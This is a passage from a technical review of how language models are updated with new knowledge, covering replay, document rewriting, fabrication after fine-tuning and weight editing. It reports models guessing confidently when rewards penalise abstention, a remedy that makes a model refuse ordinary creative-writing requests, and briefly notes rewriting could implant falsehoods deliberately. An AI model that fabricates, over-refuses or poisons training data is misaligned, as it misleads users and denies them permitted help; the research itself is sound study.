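The table shows results for models with 3 billion weights, relative to the model retrained in July 2024. Lower is better. A score of 0.082 means that the model gave the correct token about 8% less probability than the retrained model did, on a geometric average.

| Method | Total tokens | Older months | Newest month |
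|---|---|---|---|
| New text only | 440 billion | 0.082 | −0.011 |
| New text only, with a lower peak learning rate each month | 440 billion | 0.058 | −0.002 |
| Equal text from every month | 440 billion | 0.001 | 0.044 |
| Half new text | 440 billion | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Half new text, with a lower peak learning rate each month | 440 billion | −0.002 | 0.016 |
| Half new text, with a lower peak learning rate each month | 220 billion | 0.025 | 0.055 |
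| Seven models trained from scratch | 1.16 trillion | −0.003 | 0.037 |

Without replay, the models forgot much of what they had learned from older web text. Using half the training budget for older text and lowering the peak learning rate over time prevented nearly all of this forgetting. The updated models also did better than the retrained ones on the newest month of data, partly because a model retrained every two years is often more than a year old.

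How much training continued pretraining saves depends on how often the developer needs a new model. The last of the seven retrained models used 220 billion tokens, half as many as the best series of updates, and a series limited to 220 billion was clearly worse. So continued pretraining did not reduce the training needed to produce a single model in July 2024. But a developer who already had last month's model could update it with 2.9 billion tokens, about 1.3% of the tokens needed to train a new one.

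Replay did not help with every subject. It improved predictions of the documentation for NumPy, an old programming library, but worsened them for PyTorch, a newer one, because much of the replayed text came from before PyTorch existed. For facts in Wikipedia, models trained without replay remained competitive, even on facts that had not changed, probably because later snapshots repeated many of those facts.

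The retrained models still did better on NumPy and on questions about English usage, and averaged 50.6% on 22 general tests, against 50.1% for the best updated model. Perplexity is a poor measure of fabrication because it measures how well a model predicts existing text, not what it answers when it lacks the information. Li and colleagues looked for versions of their dated tests that measured accuracy instead, but the results were too noisy to be useful.

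A developer generally has to retrain from scratch to change the model's architecture or make it much larger, because the old weights do not fit the new network. Another common reason is a new tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, since the model learned to predict the old tokens. Li and colleagues used the same tokenizer for all eleven years, so their results do not show how much an outdated one would harm performance. Retraining from scratch is also the only dependable way to remove the influence of particular documents, for example after a legal ruling, because further training may leave traces of them in the weights.

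### Six open models updated on newer web text

Li and colleagues trained their own models from scratch. In September 2026, Öncel and colleagues reported the results of updating six models that other organizations had already released. The models had 1 to 8 billion weights: two from the OLMo 2 family, three Llama models and Gemma 3 1B. The new text ran from March 2024 to June 2025, but Gemma's started in mid-August 2024 because its cutoff is later. They did not separately replay older data, relying instead on the old pages that newer snapshots contain.

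The test was Daily Oracle, a set of true/false and four-option questions that a program generates from each day's news. About 9,700 of the questions concerned events after December 2023, the cutoff of five of the models. The score, Macro-F1, averages an F1 value over the possible answers:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the answer "true", precision is the share of the model's "true" answers that are right, and recall is the share of true statements that it identifies. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "true" and "false", so it is lower when a model favors one answer regardless of the statement. If half the statements are true, a model that always answers "false" has an accuracy of 50% but a Macro-F1 of 0.33.

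The table shows the change in Macro-F1 for the best updated version of each model. The last column gives results on a separate set of questions about pages published after all the training text.

| Model | Original training tokens | After cutoff | Before cutoff | After all training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4 trillion | +0.09 | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2 trillion | +0.07 | +0.04 | +0.03 |
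| OLMo 2 1B | 4 trillion | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.02 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9 trillion | +0.04 | +0.02 | +0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 trillion | +0.02 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9 trillion | −0.01 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| Average | | +0.043 | +0.027 | +0.028 |

The average gain on after-cutoff questions was 0.043, but gains varied greatly between model families. Öncel and colleagues suspect that models with more original training per weight have less capacity left to learn. Llama 3.1 8B does not fit that pattern, and with only six models the correlation was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.16). Repeating the training of two models changed scores by up to 0.015, so the smallest differences in the table may be noise.

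The last column covers events that no model could have learned about from the new text, yet the average score still rose by 0.028, about as much as on questions from before the cutoff. Öncel and colleagues take this as a sign that the models gained current background knowledge and did not just memorize pages. It also suggests that much of the 0.043 gain on the new events did not come from learning about them. If about 0.03 reflects a general improvement at answering news questions, only about 0.015 comes from learning about the new events, though this estimate is rough because the questions differ.

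Some of the general improvement came from more balanced guessing between true and false. In one updated version of Gemma, Macro-F1 on true/false questions about information from after the cutoff rose from 0.49 to 0.60, but accuracy rose only from 56% to 60%.

There are also signs of real learning, since the updated models' lead over the originals was larger for more recent events. Llama 3.2 3B gained 0.027 on events from the first half of 2024 and 0.084 on those from the first half of 2025. Dividing the same text into three six-month updates produced nearly the same final score for 2025, and the score on pre-cutoff questions barely changed (0.535 against 0.536).

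Training on more text did not help much. Öncel and colleagues compared 6 billion tokens from the pages with the highest quality ratings with 40 billion tokens chosen less strictly. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 1B scored about the same with either set, and OLMo 2 1B improved only from 0.49 to 0.51 with the larger one. Training Gemma on the smaller set seven times made little difference. In the two models they tracked during training, most of the improvement came in the first third of the run.

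#### Answers gained and lost

An average can rise even while a model loses many answers. Öncel and colleagues therefore counted the questions that each model got wrong before the update and right afterward, and the reverse. On after-cutoff true/false questions, OLMo 2 7B gained 25.3% and lost 13.1%, for a net gain of 12.2 percentage points. Across 191 comparisons, with different models, learning rates and training sets, the best-fitting line was

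share lost = 0.60 × share gained + 0.025

An update that gains 20% of the answers would be expected to lose 14.5%. Each additional answer gained came with the loss of about 0.6 answers that had been right. Higher learning rates increased both gains and losses, and no setting produced large gains with almost no losses. Gains exceeded losses in 82% of cases.

But these counts include lucky guesses. A model that guessed true or false at random before and after an update would "gain" 25% of the answers and "lose" another 25% without learning or forgetting anything. The ratio of 0.6 therefore measures how many answers changed and probably overstates how many facts the models forgot. General abilities changed little. Each model's average on thirteen standard tests stayed within 1 percentage point of the original, although the OLMo 2 models lost several points on one common-sense test.

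#### After post-training

To test whether the gains would last in a finished assistant, Öncel and colleagues gave the original and updated versions of two models the same post-training. They used supervised fine-tuning on example responses, then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to favor the better of two responses. The table gives accuracy on after-cutoff questions, averaged over the two question formats.

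| Model | Original | Updated |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, before post-training | 52% | 58% |
| OLMo 2 7B, after fine-tuning | 48% | 51.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B, after fine-tuning and DPO | 48.5% | 52.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after fine-tuning | 45.5% | 46.5% to 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after fine-tuning and DPO | 48.5% | 46% to 51% |

OLMo 2 7B kept more than half of its lead. For Llama 3.1 8B, the result depended on the training settings. All three updated versions beat the original after fine-tuning, but only one still did after DPO. Developers should therefore test the finished assistant as well as the updated pretrained model.

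#### What a forced choice leaves out

All of these questions made the model choose an answer, so they don't measure whether it would have abstained if it could, or how often it would have invented a name or a date in reply to an open question. *FinCutBench* showed that models with similar forced-choice scores can differ greatly in this. An update that raises Macro-F1 by 0.043 could also make a model less likely to abstain, especially since training on unfamiliar facts can encourage fabrication. Testing for this would require asking the post-trained models open questions about untaught and invented events, before and after the update.

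### Why one mention is often not enough

Öncel and colleagues wrote extra questions about articles known to be in the training text. The models improved about as much on these as on Daily Oracle, where only about 1% of the questions came from such articles. This is good evidence that the models were not reciting articles, but it also means that training on the article containing an answer gave little extra help.

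In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang, Park and colleagues had found a likely reason. They resumed pretraining OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. Some passages appeared once and others ten times, either repeated word for word or reworded, with 100 training steps between appearances. After each appearance, the model gave the fact a higher probability, but this effect faded as training continued on other text, quickly at first and then more slowly.

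Repeated mentions add up only if each one comes before the effect of the last has worn off. Most events that appear on just one or two pages of a large crawl will not be repeated soon enough. Identical copies raised the probability more than rewordings did, but their effect faded faster, and after 2,000 steps the two were about level. The larger model gained more from each appearance. Factors other than frequency also matter, since *LMEnt* (2025) found that models forgot some facts that appeared more than 1,000 times in their training text and learned some that appeared ten times or fewer.

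The way a fact is worded in the training data also affects what a model learns. A model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer a question that requires "B is A", so ten copies of one sentence may teach it little more than how to complete that sentence. This is a problem for new facts, which may exist only in a press release and a few articles that copy it, while well-known facts appear on the web in many forms.

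### Rewriting the source documents

A developer can supply the missing variety by having a language model rewrite each document many times, then continuing pretraining on the results. *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama 2 7B, whose cutoff was September 2022, using 117 news articles about events in 2023 and 2024 and 468 open questions about them. Training on the articles alone helped only modestly. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of rewritten versions, up to 40 per article, and with varied styles of rewriting it came close to that of a model that could retrieve the articles. Llama 2 could write useful versions itself, which matters because a newer model might already know the events. However, performance on general tests tended to fall as the amount of rewritten text grew.

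*Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) introduces EntiGraph, a more systematic method of rewriting. A language model lists the people, places and ideas in a document, then writes about how each pair or group of three is related. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to turn 265 articles and short books, with 1.3 million tokens, into 455 million tokens, and continued the pretraining of Llama 3 8B on them with some replay. The model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the documents, without access to them, rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. Training on the original documents alone lowered its accuracy. With retrieval, the original model reached 60.4% and the updated model 62.6%.

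Rewriting adds no information, so Yang and colleagues offered a simple mathematical account of why it helps. Suppose a document connects A with B and B with C. A model trained on it may learn both links but not the one between A and C, which a rewritten version can state outright. After t rounds of rewriting, the share of possible links that the model knows is approximately

accuracy(t) ≈ p + C × (1 − Σₖ μₖ(1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

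Here p is the share of links stated in the source, and C controls how many more the rewriting can add by deduction. The links fall into groups, where μₖ is the relative size of group k and aₖ is the chance that one round covers a given link in it. Links with a high aₖ appear early and the rest take much longer, so progress slows and finally stops at p + C. The formula fitted the measured accuracy closely up to 455 million tokens. It also implies that rewriting cannot teach a fact that does not follow from the source.

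Later methods vary the text further. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges et al., 2025) introduces Active Reading, in which the model first proposes ways to study a particular document, such as drawing up a timeline or quizzing itself, and then writes new text in each of those ways. Lin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on different versions of the same Wikipedia articles, with 10% replay, and tested it on obscure facts from those articles.

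| Training text | Right answers |
|---|---|
| No further training | 7.4% |
| Original articles, repeated | 15.9% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% |
| Active Reading | 66.3% |

The last figure is about the same as the 65.9% the original model scored when given the relevant article. But these articles were old and had probably appeared in the model's pretraining data, so the experiment shows better recall of obscure facts and not necessarily the learning of new ones.

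A simpler method may work as well. In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrote source documents using seven fixed prompts, which asked for case studies, implications, a teacher's explanation and the like. Training Qwen2.5 7B on 120 million tokens of text rewritten from 200 short Wikipedia passages raised its accuracy on questions about them from 31.3% to 91.3%, almost equal to its score when given the passages. Plain rephrasing reached 86.9% with the same number of tokens, so most of the gain on these fairly simple questions came from the quantity of text. On the documents that Yang and colleagues had used, the seven prompts reached 57.0%, slightly above EntiGraph, even though a much cheaper model wrote the text. Tang and colleagues did not test rapidly changing knowledge, where two source documents may disagree because one is out of date.

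Rewriting on this scale is practical only for selected documents. EntiGraph produced 350 tokens for every original one. At that ratio, the 6 billion tokens that Öncel and colleagues used would become 2.1 trillion, more than Gemma 3 1B was originally trained on. *KItCAT* (September 2026) may reduce the need for rewriting. It corrupts parts of the input during training, for example by masking words, so that the model cannot rely on the exact wording. On a set of documents about companies, this method scored 26.8 with only the original text. Ordinary training scored 22.4 with nine times as much text, produced by rephrasing, and 24.5 with five times as much, produced by EntiGraph. Combining the method with rewritten text worked better still.

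The rewriting model can also introduce errors, which the updated model will learn as facts. Tang and colleagues instruct the rewriting model to use only what is in the source, but a developer should still check a sample of the rewritten text. Someone could also use the same technique to implant a falsehood deliberately.

Training on varied text appears to reduce fabrication about the documents the text covers. Yang and colleagues asked their updated models to summarize the articles from memory and had GPT-4 check each claim. When asked for longer summaries, the model trained on the original text made many more false claims and added few that were correct and important. The model trained with EntiGraph added important points with only slightly more false claims.

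Learning many documents at once is harder. When Lin and colleagues trained on 16 times as many Wikipedia articles, accuracy on the original set fell sharply. They recovered it by raising the learning rate thirtyfold and adding far more ordinary pretraining text. Before accuracy recovered, one version of the model answered that Geoffrey Hinton had won the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The article mentioned the award, but Hinton won it in a different year. The model had learned enough from the article to give a plausible but wrong answer.

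## Why training on new facts can increase fabrication

Researchers use the word "hallucination" for two different effects of training on new facts. One is forgetting, as when a model that used to place Milan in Italy now places it in Greece. The other is guessing, as when a model that used to answer "I don't know" when asked who won a recent election now names someone. Researchers can test for forgetting with questions the model answered correctly before the update, and for guessing with questions it has no basis to answer, such as those about untaught facts. Most controlled experiments measure forgetting, but guessing is the greater danger with recent events because the model had no earlier knowledge of them to lose.

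### Forgetting known facts

In the best-known experiment on forgetting, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on short factual questions with answers and varied how many of the facts were new to it (*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, 2024). To find out what the model already knew, they asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt. For each set, they recorded the greedy answer, which always uses the most probable next token, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. They then sorted the facts into four categories.

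| Category | Answers before fine-tuning | Example | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Greedy answer always right | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| Maybe known | Greedy answer sometimes right | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| Weakly known | Greedy answer never right, sampled answer sometimes right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
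| Unknown | No answer ever right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on separate test questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the training data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Up to then the unknown examples did no harm, and removing them barely changed the result. By 50 passes the model had memorized everything, and accuracy had fallen most where the share of unknown examples was highest. A linear formula fitted the results well (R² = 0.86):

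test accuracy in % = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the fraction of the training set made up of known examples the model has learned, and U is the fraction made up of unknown examples it has learned. If half the set is unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by about 4 percentage points. With such a set, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes.

Some of the losses were much larger than this average. After 50 training passes on unknown facts alone, the model's accuracy on questions about highly known facts was 55.8%, compared with 95.6% at the early stopping point. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were not in the training set. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was learning a general habit of answering without a basis. But damage to the stored facts would also lower accuracy, so the result fits either explanation.

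In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (April 2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues argued that fabrication increases mainly because training on new facts damages stored ones. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 facts it already knew well and 8,000 it didn't know, and tested it on other facts it knew well. Accuracy on the test facts reached 93% in the first pass or two through the training data, while the model was learning the question format. It then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the new facts, and stopped falling once it had learned them. Accuracy did not fall this way when the researchers trained only on known facts, so the new facts caused the loss, not fine-tuning itself. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, showed the same pattern.

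#### Interference between similar names

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations: a general habit of answering, a shortage of storage space, and interference between similar names. To tell them apart, they taught the model a country for each of many invented places. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. With a million new facts, the realistic names cut accuracy on real places by 39 points from its peak, while the codes cut it by no more than 4. A shortage of space or a habit of answering should have done similar harm in both cases, so the results point to interference between similar names.

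Forgetting also increased with similarity. With 10,000 new facts, accuracy fell by 2.1 points for codes and 10.3 for realistic names. Replacing one part of a name with a piece of code reduced the drop to 7.2 points, and replacing two parts reduced it to 3.8.

To explain this, the researchers treat the model as a memory that pairs a vector k for each subject with a vector u for each answer. Teaching the model answer a for a new subject j also changes the score of any answer y for an old subject h:

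change in score ≈ η × ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

Here η is the learning rate, and ū is the average answer vector under the model's current predictions. The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which is large when two vectors point in similar directions, so the last factor measures the overlap between the two subjects. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, because the model represents the two names similarly. One such change rarely matters, but thousands of them add up, and the model gets Milan wrong once "Greece" scores higher than "Italy". The model retains a fact longer when the right answer scores well above the next-best answer. The theory predicts which new facts will do more harm, but not exactly how much.

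News probably belongs at the harmful end of this range, since new ministers, companies and towns usually have names that resemble older ones.

#### Remedies that still let the model learn

Gekhman and colleagues suggested stopping training early or removing the unknown examples. Both reduce forgetting, but neither is much use for an update, because the model then learns few or none of the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues found the same problem when they trained only some of the model's layers.

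| What they trained | New facts learned | Accuracy on other known facts |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All weights, with known facts only | – | 95.8% |

They had more success with self-distillation. The developer first trains the model for one pass on known facts and saves a frozen copy. Training then continues on known and new facts together, with a penalty for drifting away from the copy's predictions:

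loss = next-token loss + λ × KL(frozen copy ‖ current model)

KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With self-distillation, accuracy on known facts fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as before (within 1.5 points). Several methods that limit the change in the weights, including LoRA adapters, left accuracy on known facts between 78% and 84%, compared with 91% for self-distillation.

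Self-distillation also helped with Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses in which facts appear only incidentally. Accuracy on known facts fell 1.7 points from its peak with self-distillation and 7.4 points without it, and response quality did not suffer. These results don't show that the method reduces guessing. In the main experiment, the frozen copy had trained only on questions with answers, so staying close to it would not teach the model to abstain.

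#### When every example of one kind is new

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, also measured forgetting. For their Biography-Reasoning dataset, they invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a field of study and a university. They used continued pretraining to teach Qwen2.5 1.5B the facts about 2,000 of them, then used half of these people as known examples in fine-tuning and kept the other half for testing. The remaining 1,000 people were unknown to the model.

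When the fine-tuning examples about universities all concerned unknown people, the model's accuracy on the test people's universities fell from 44.2% to 17.9%, even though it had learned about those people beforehand. Results were similar for the other three kinds of fact. Each time, accuracy fell by at most about 3 points on the kinds of fact that still had examples about known people.

The overall share of new facts mattered less than whether one kind of fact was entirely new. Replacing some of the known people with unknown ones did little harm until most were unknown. But when the researchers also removed the remaining known ones, even a small number of unknown people caused severe losses. The model was also trained on fewer questions of that kind, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a developer who trains a model on this year's election winners could sensibly include some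 earlier winners the model can already name.

The damage spread more through similar wording than through similar meaning. After the model trained on unknown facts in one reasoning task, its performance fell by 16.6% on questions with similar wording but a different meaning, and by only 6.7% on questions with the same meaning in different words.

Dang and colleagues propose a remedy called KnownPatch, which ends training with a small set of facts the model already knows. When these made up 20% of the data and everything before them was unknown, accuracy on known facts came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Mixing the same examples in throughout training worked less well. KnownPatch also helped with kinds of fact that the final examples did not cover. However, these experiments normally used three passes through the data, too few for the model to learn most of the new facts,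 which took 20. KnownPatch therefore has less support than self-distillation as a way to add knowledge safely.

#### Where the damage occurs

Dang and colleagues found that as the share of new facts grew, the model's attention to the person's name fell and it relied more on the rest of the question. Penalizing changes in the output of the attention layers reduced forgetting. But on questions about real facts, accuracy improved even though attention to the name fell further, so weaker attention cannot be the whole cause.

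Zucchet and colleagues concluded instead that new entries were corrupting old ones in the feed-forward layers. When they fine-tuned small models on new people, the attention patterns hardly changed, and they reproduced the rapid forgetting in a tiny network with no attention layers. Kaplan and colleagues' results from training only the feed-forward layers support this conclusion. The two accounts may differ partly because Zucchet's models were trained further on the same kind of biography, while Dang's were also learning to answer questions. On present evidence, interference in the feed-forward layers explains more of the forgetting than the loss of attention, which may be a symptom of that interference or an additional cause.

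### Guessing at unknown facts

Even before fine-tuning, the small models that Zucchet and colleagues trained tended to guess, making overconfident predictions about people they had never seen. The researchers compared the models' loss with that of an ideal model that has the overall frequency of each answer but no information about any individual. Suppose there are 50 equally common universities. For a stranger, the ideal model gives each a probability of 2%, and its loss is −ln(0.02), or about 3.9. A model that puts 90% on one wrong university and divides the rest equally has a loss of about 6.2, so a loss higher than the ideal model's is a sign of overconfidence.

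Fine-tuning can strengthen or weaken this tendency. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that a model's answers to unfamiliar questions imitate the answers attached to the unfamiliar examples in its training data. When a model trains on a question it knows nothing about, it struggles to link that question to its answer. But it can still reduce its loss by predicting the kind of answer that unfamiliar questions usually get. They call this a "blind guess":

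blind guess = the single distribution of answers P that minimizes Σᵢ loss(P, answerᵢ) over the unfamiliar examples

In ordinary fine-tuning, the blind guess reflects how often each answer occurs among those examples. If the answer is always "I don't know", the blind guess is also "I don't know", whereas if the answers are the names of election winners, it is a plausible name.

Kang and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B. In one experiment with four-option questions, the right answers to the unfamiliar training examples were always B or C, in equal numbers. On familiar test questions the model still favored the right letter, but as the questions became less familiar, its answers approached half B and half C. In another experiment, they trained three versions of the model on open trivia questions:

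| Answers to the training questions | Behavior as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| Correct answers throughout | More wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, correct answers for the rest | More abstentions |
| The same number of "I don't know" answers, placed at random | No change in how often it abstained |

The third version shows that refusals added to the training data have to be attached to questions the model cannot answer.

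Fine-tuning on post-cutoff facts is close to the worst case for fabrication, because nearly every example is unfamiliar and each comes with a confident, specific answer. A question about an event from the same months that the fine-tuning data doesn't cover will look much like those examples, so the model is likely to make up a confident, specific answer.

A 2024 experiment by Gekhman and colleagues suggests how much the training labels matter. When half the training examples contained facts the model didn't know, the fine-tuned model answered every test question, and 57% of its answers were wrong at the early stopping point. When the researchers replaced the answers to the unknown examples with "I don't know", the model answered 59% of the questions. Wrong answers fell to about 22% of all questions, and right answers fell from 43% to about 36%.

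However, that remedy does not teach the model the unknown facts. An update has to train the model to answer questions about those facts and to say "I don't know" to other unfamiliar questions, much as Zheng and colleagues trained their models to prefer abstaining on unknown people and events. The model then has to learn the new facts well enough to distinguish them from the ones it wasn't taught. Otherwise, when it has to guess, it will sometimes give a name and sometimes abstain.

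#### A direct test with ordinary responses

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested whether unknown facts also encourage guessing when they appear in ordinary assistant responses. They split the training responses for Qwen 3 4B into individual claims and checked which ones the model could already recall. They then trained three versions of the model on the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, varying only the factual claims in the answers. Finally, they asked each version for biographies of 500 people.

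| Known share of factual claims in training | Biographies refused | Correct claims in the others |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

The model refused far more often when trained only on known claims, although the training data for all three versions contained the same number of refusals. Half unknown claims did almost as much harm as all unknown claims. Refusals measure guessing fairly directly, while errors in the finished biographies could come from guessing or forgetting. However, the training answers also contained fewer claims as the share of known claims fell (an average of 16.5 in the first version and 12.6 in the last), and the test covered only one model. Even so, the fall from 214 refusals to 13 is too large to dismiss easily.

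The researchers turned this into a remedy called Recall Rewrite. For each factual claim in a training response, a larger model writes five questions, and the model about to be fine-tuned answers each one twice. The claim stays if at least two questions produce an answer that supports it and no more than two produce one that contradicts it. The larger model removes claims that fail this test and rewrites the response, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains.

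Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same dataset, this raised the share of correct claims in biographies from 36.0% to 56.2% and the number of refusals from 4 to 252. However, the number of correct claims fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561. On questions about made-up concepts, the model refused 66.3% of those it should have refused, up from 43.9%. It also refused more questions that had real answers, and it refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, most of them requests for creative writing.

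Recall Rewrite would delete the claims an update is meant to teach. Becker and colleagues consider retrieval or continued pretraining better than fine-tuning for adding knowledge, and would keep fine-tuning for behavior. A developer could therefore teach the new facts through documents first, then check the post-training responses against what the updated model can recall.

#### Rewards for guessing

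Reinforcement learning can also encourage guessing, depending on how it scores abstention. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. A random guess among four options then earns, on average,

¼ × 2 + ¾ × (−3) = −1.75

When abstaining carried the same 3-point penalty as a wrong answer, guessing was the better choice, and the model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions. It increasingly abstained when there was no penalty for doing so, which made answering worthwhile only with more than a 60% chance of being right.

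It is hard to balance accuracy and abstention. *KARL* (2026) found that models stopped abstaining entirely after ordinary fine-tuning or training with rewards based only on right or wrong answers. Several existing methods that encouraged abstention made models much less accurate, and in one setting a model soon abstained on every question. The paper's own method bases the reward partly on what the model knows. It raised accuracy about as much as the right-or-wrong reward did, and the model abstained far more often.

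Rewarding a false answer can reinforce it without making the model guess more on other questions. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) examined cases in which reinforcement learning had rewarded a model's own false answer. The model became less likely to choose "None of the above" on that question and kept the false answer as training continued. There was no consistent change on questions outside the training set. Teaching a model particular falsehoods may therefore affect its general willingness to abstain less than training it on confident answers to many unfamiliar questions.

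### Mistral Small and PLLuM

Pęzik and colleagues made a comparison outside the laboratory using LLMLagBench, the news test for finding a model's real cutoff. They tested Mistral Small 3.2, which has 24 billion weights, and a model from the Polish PLLuM family, whose developers had built it by continuing Mistral Small's pretraining. Mistral Small refused nearly all the questions about events in 2025 and got all 15 that it attempted wrong. On 252 questions about events after the cutoff, PLLuM received no credit on 81.4%, partial credit on 10.7% and full credit on 7.9%.

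A score of zero can mean a wrong answer or a refusal, and there is no separate refusal rate for PLLuM. But about 47 of its answers earned some credit, so it must have attempted at least three times as many questions as Mistral Small. Pęzik and colleagues attribute the full marks to lucky guesses and errors by the judge.

The continued pretraining may have made PLLuM more likely to guess, but its post-training also differed from Mistral's. The project fine-tuned its models on its own mixture of human-written, synthetic and converted instructions (*PLLuM*, 2025). It also trained the chat versions on human preferences, according to the PLLuM model card. Any of these steps could have weakened the tendency to refuse that Mistral had learned. Pęzik and colleagues attribute the difference to stronger instruction tuning in the original model.

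A fair comparison would give both models the same post-training. *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (2025) includes something close to the missing control, a smaller Mistral model fine-tuned on the Polish instructions without continued pretraining. But the researchers tested it on Polish language and culture, not on recent events. Until someone runs a fair comparison, the Mistral and PLLuM results show only that an updated model can lose much of the original's caution.

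### From questions and answers to documents

Most of these experiments fine-tuned models on question-answer pairs or assistant responses. Continued pretraining on documents differs from such fine-tuning in ways that matter for both effects.

Forgetting can occur when training on documents, since Zucchet and colleagues trained their models only on biographies, without any questions. Forgetting was greater when there were more new people, and it did not occur when the researchers fine-tuned on some of the original people again.

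The amount of training also matters. Dang and colleagues repeated their experiment with continued pretraining, although the text was still question-answer pairs joined together. The table shows how accurately the model gave known people's birth years when the birth-year examples in training were about known or unknown people.

| Setting | Known people in training | Unknown people in training |
|---|---|---|
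| Original | 65.5% | 56.0% |
| Smaller batches (1 example instead of 16) | 41.9% | 1.9% |
| Shorter passages (32 tokens instead of 512) | 47.7% | 8.1% |
| Ten times as much data | 81.7% | 13.0% |

The last three settings all increase the number of weight updates, which the researchers identify as the likely reason for the greater harm. A real update on several billion tokens also involves many weight updates. However, every birth-year example in the last column was new, whereas a fresh crawl of the web repeats much of what the model already knows. That repetition should protect older facts, much as the known examples did in fine-tuning. It may be why Öncel and colleagues saw little change in general abilities after updating six models on web text, even though many individual answers changed. Protection is probably weaker when the documents concentrate on obscure subjects. *PretrainRL* (2026)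 found that ordinary continued pretraining on rare facts helped a model consolidate them but risked suppressing other knowledge.

It is less clear whether training on documents encourages guessing. News articles seldom contain questions followed by answers, so they do not directly teach a model how to respond to users, which it learns mostly from the post-training that follows. Reusing old post-training responses could teach the updated model to guess if they contain facts it has forgotten, because it would be trained to state confidently what it no longer knows. The same responses could do less harm than before if the update taught the model facts in them that it previously lacked. The experiments described here do not show which happens more often, because none of them measured abstention before and after a news update while keeping the post-training the same.

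The distinction also does not hold when developers rewrite documents as questions and answers before continued pretraining, as some of the most effective methods for teaching new facts do. The model then trains on thousands of unfamiliar questions, each with a confident answer, which is the same pattern that led to guessing in fine-tuning. A sensible precaution would be to add questions about events the documents do not cover, with "I don't know" as the answer.

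## Updating by editing the weights

Knowledge editing gives a developer far more control than training on documents, and in the usual tests a single edit nearly always succeeds. It is harder to get the model to use the new fact in other contexts, and to avoid damaging the model over thousands of further edits.

### One edit from start to finish

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, give a typical example. Asked who OpenAI's chief scientist is, a model may name Ilya Sutskever because its training text predates Jakub Pachocki's appointment. Written as a subject, a relation and the old and new objects, the edit is

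(OpenAI, chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever → Jakub Pachocki)

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced ROME, which makes such an edit in one feed-forward layer. The layer has two weight matrices. The first turns the model's internal state at the current token into a long list of numbers, the key. The second, W, turns the key into a shorter list, the value, which the layer adds to the internal state. In Llama 3.1 8B a key has 14,336 numbers and a value has 4,096, so W holds about 59 million weights. ROME treats W as a table that returns a value v for each key k:

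Wk ≈ v

All the entries in W share the same weights, so changing one can disturb the others, unlike in a real table, where each entry has its own row.

The developer first chooses a layer to edit. Meng and colleagues did this by causal tracing. They added noise to the subject's name so that GPT-2 XL could no longer recall the fact, then restored the internal state at one layer and token at a time to see where this brought back the right answer. Across 1,000 statements, the feed-forward layers in the middle of the network had the largest effect, at the last token of the name. The best layer to edit varies between models. In *Moir*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) used the same method and chose layers 3 to 8 of Llama 3.1 8B but layers 12 to 17 of Qwen3 8B.

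The developer then finds the key for the subject, k*, by running short texts ending in "OpenAI" through the model and averaging the keys at the last token of the name. Meng and colleagues used 50 random openings so that the key would not depend on any one context.

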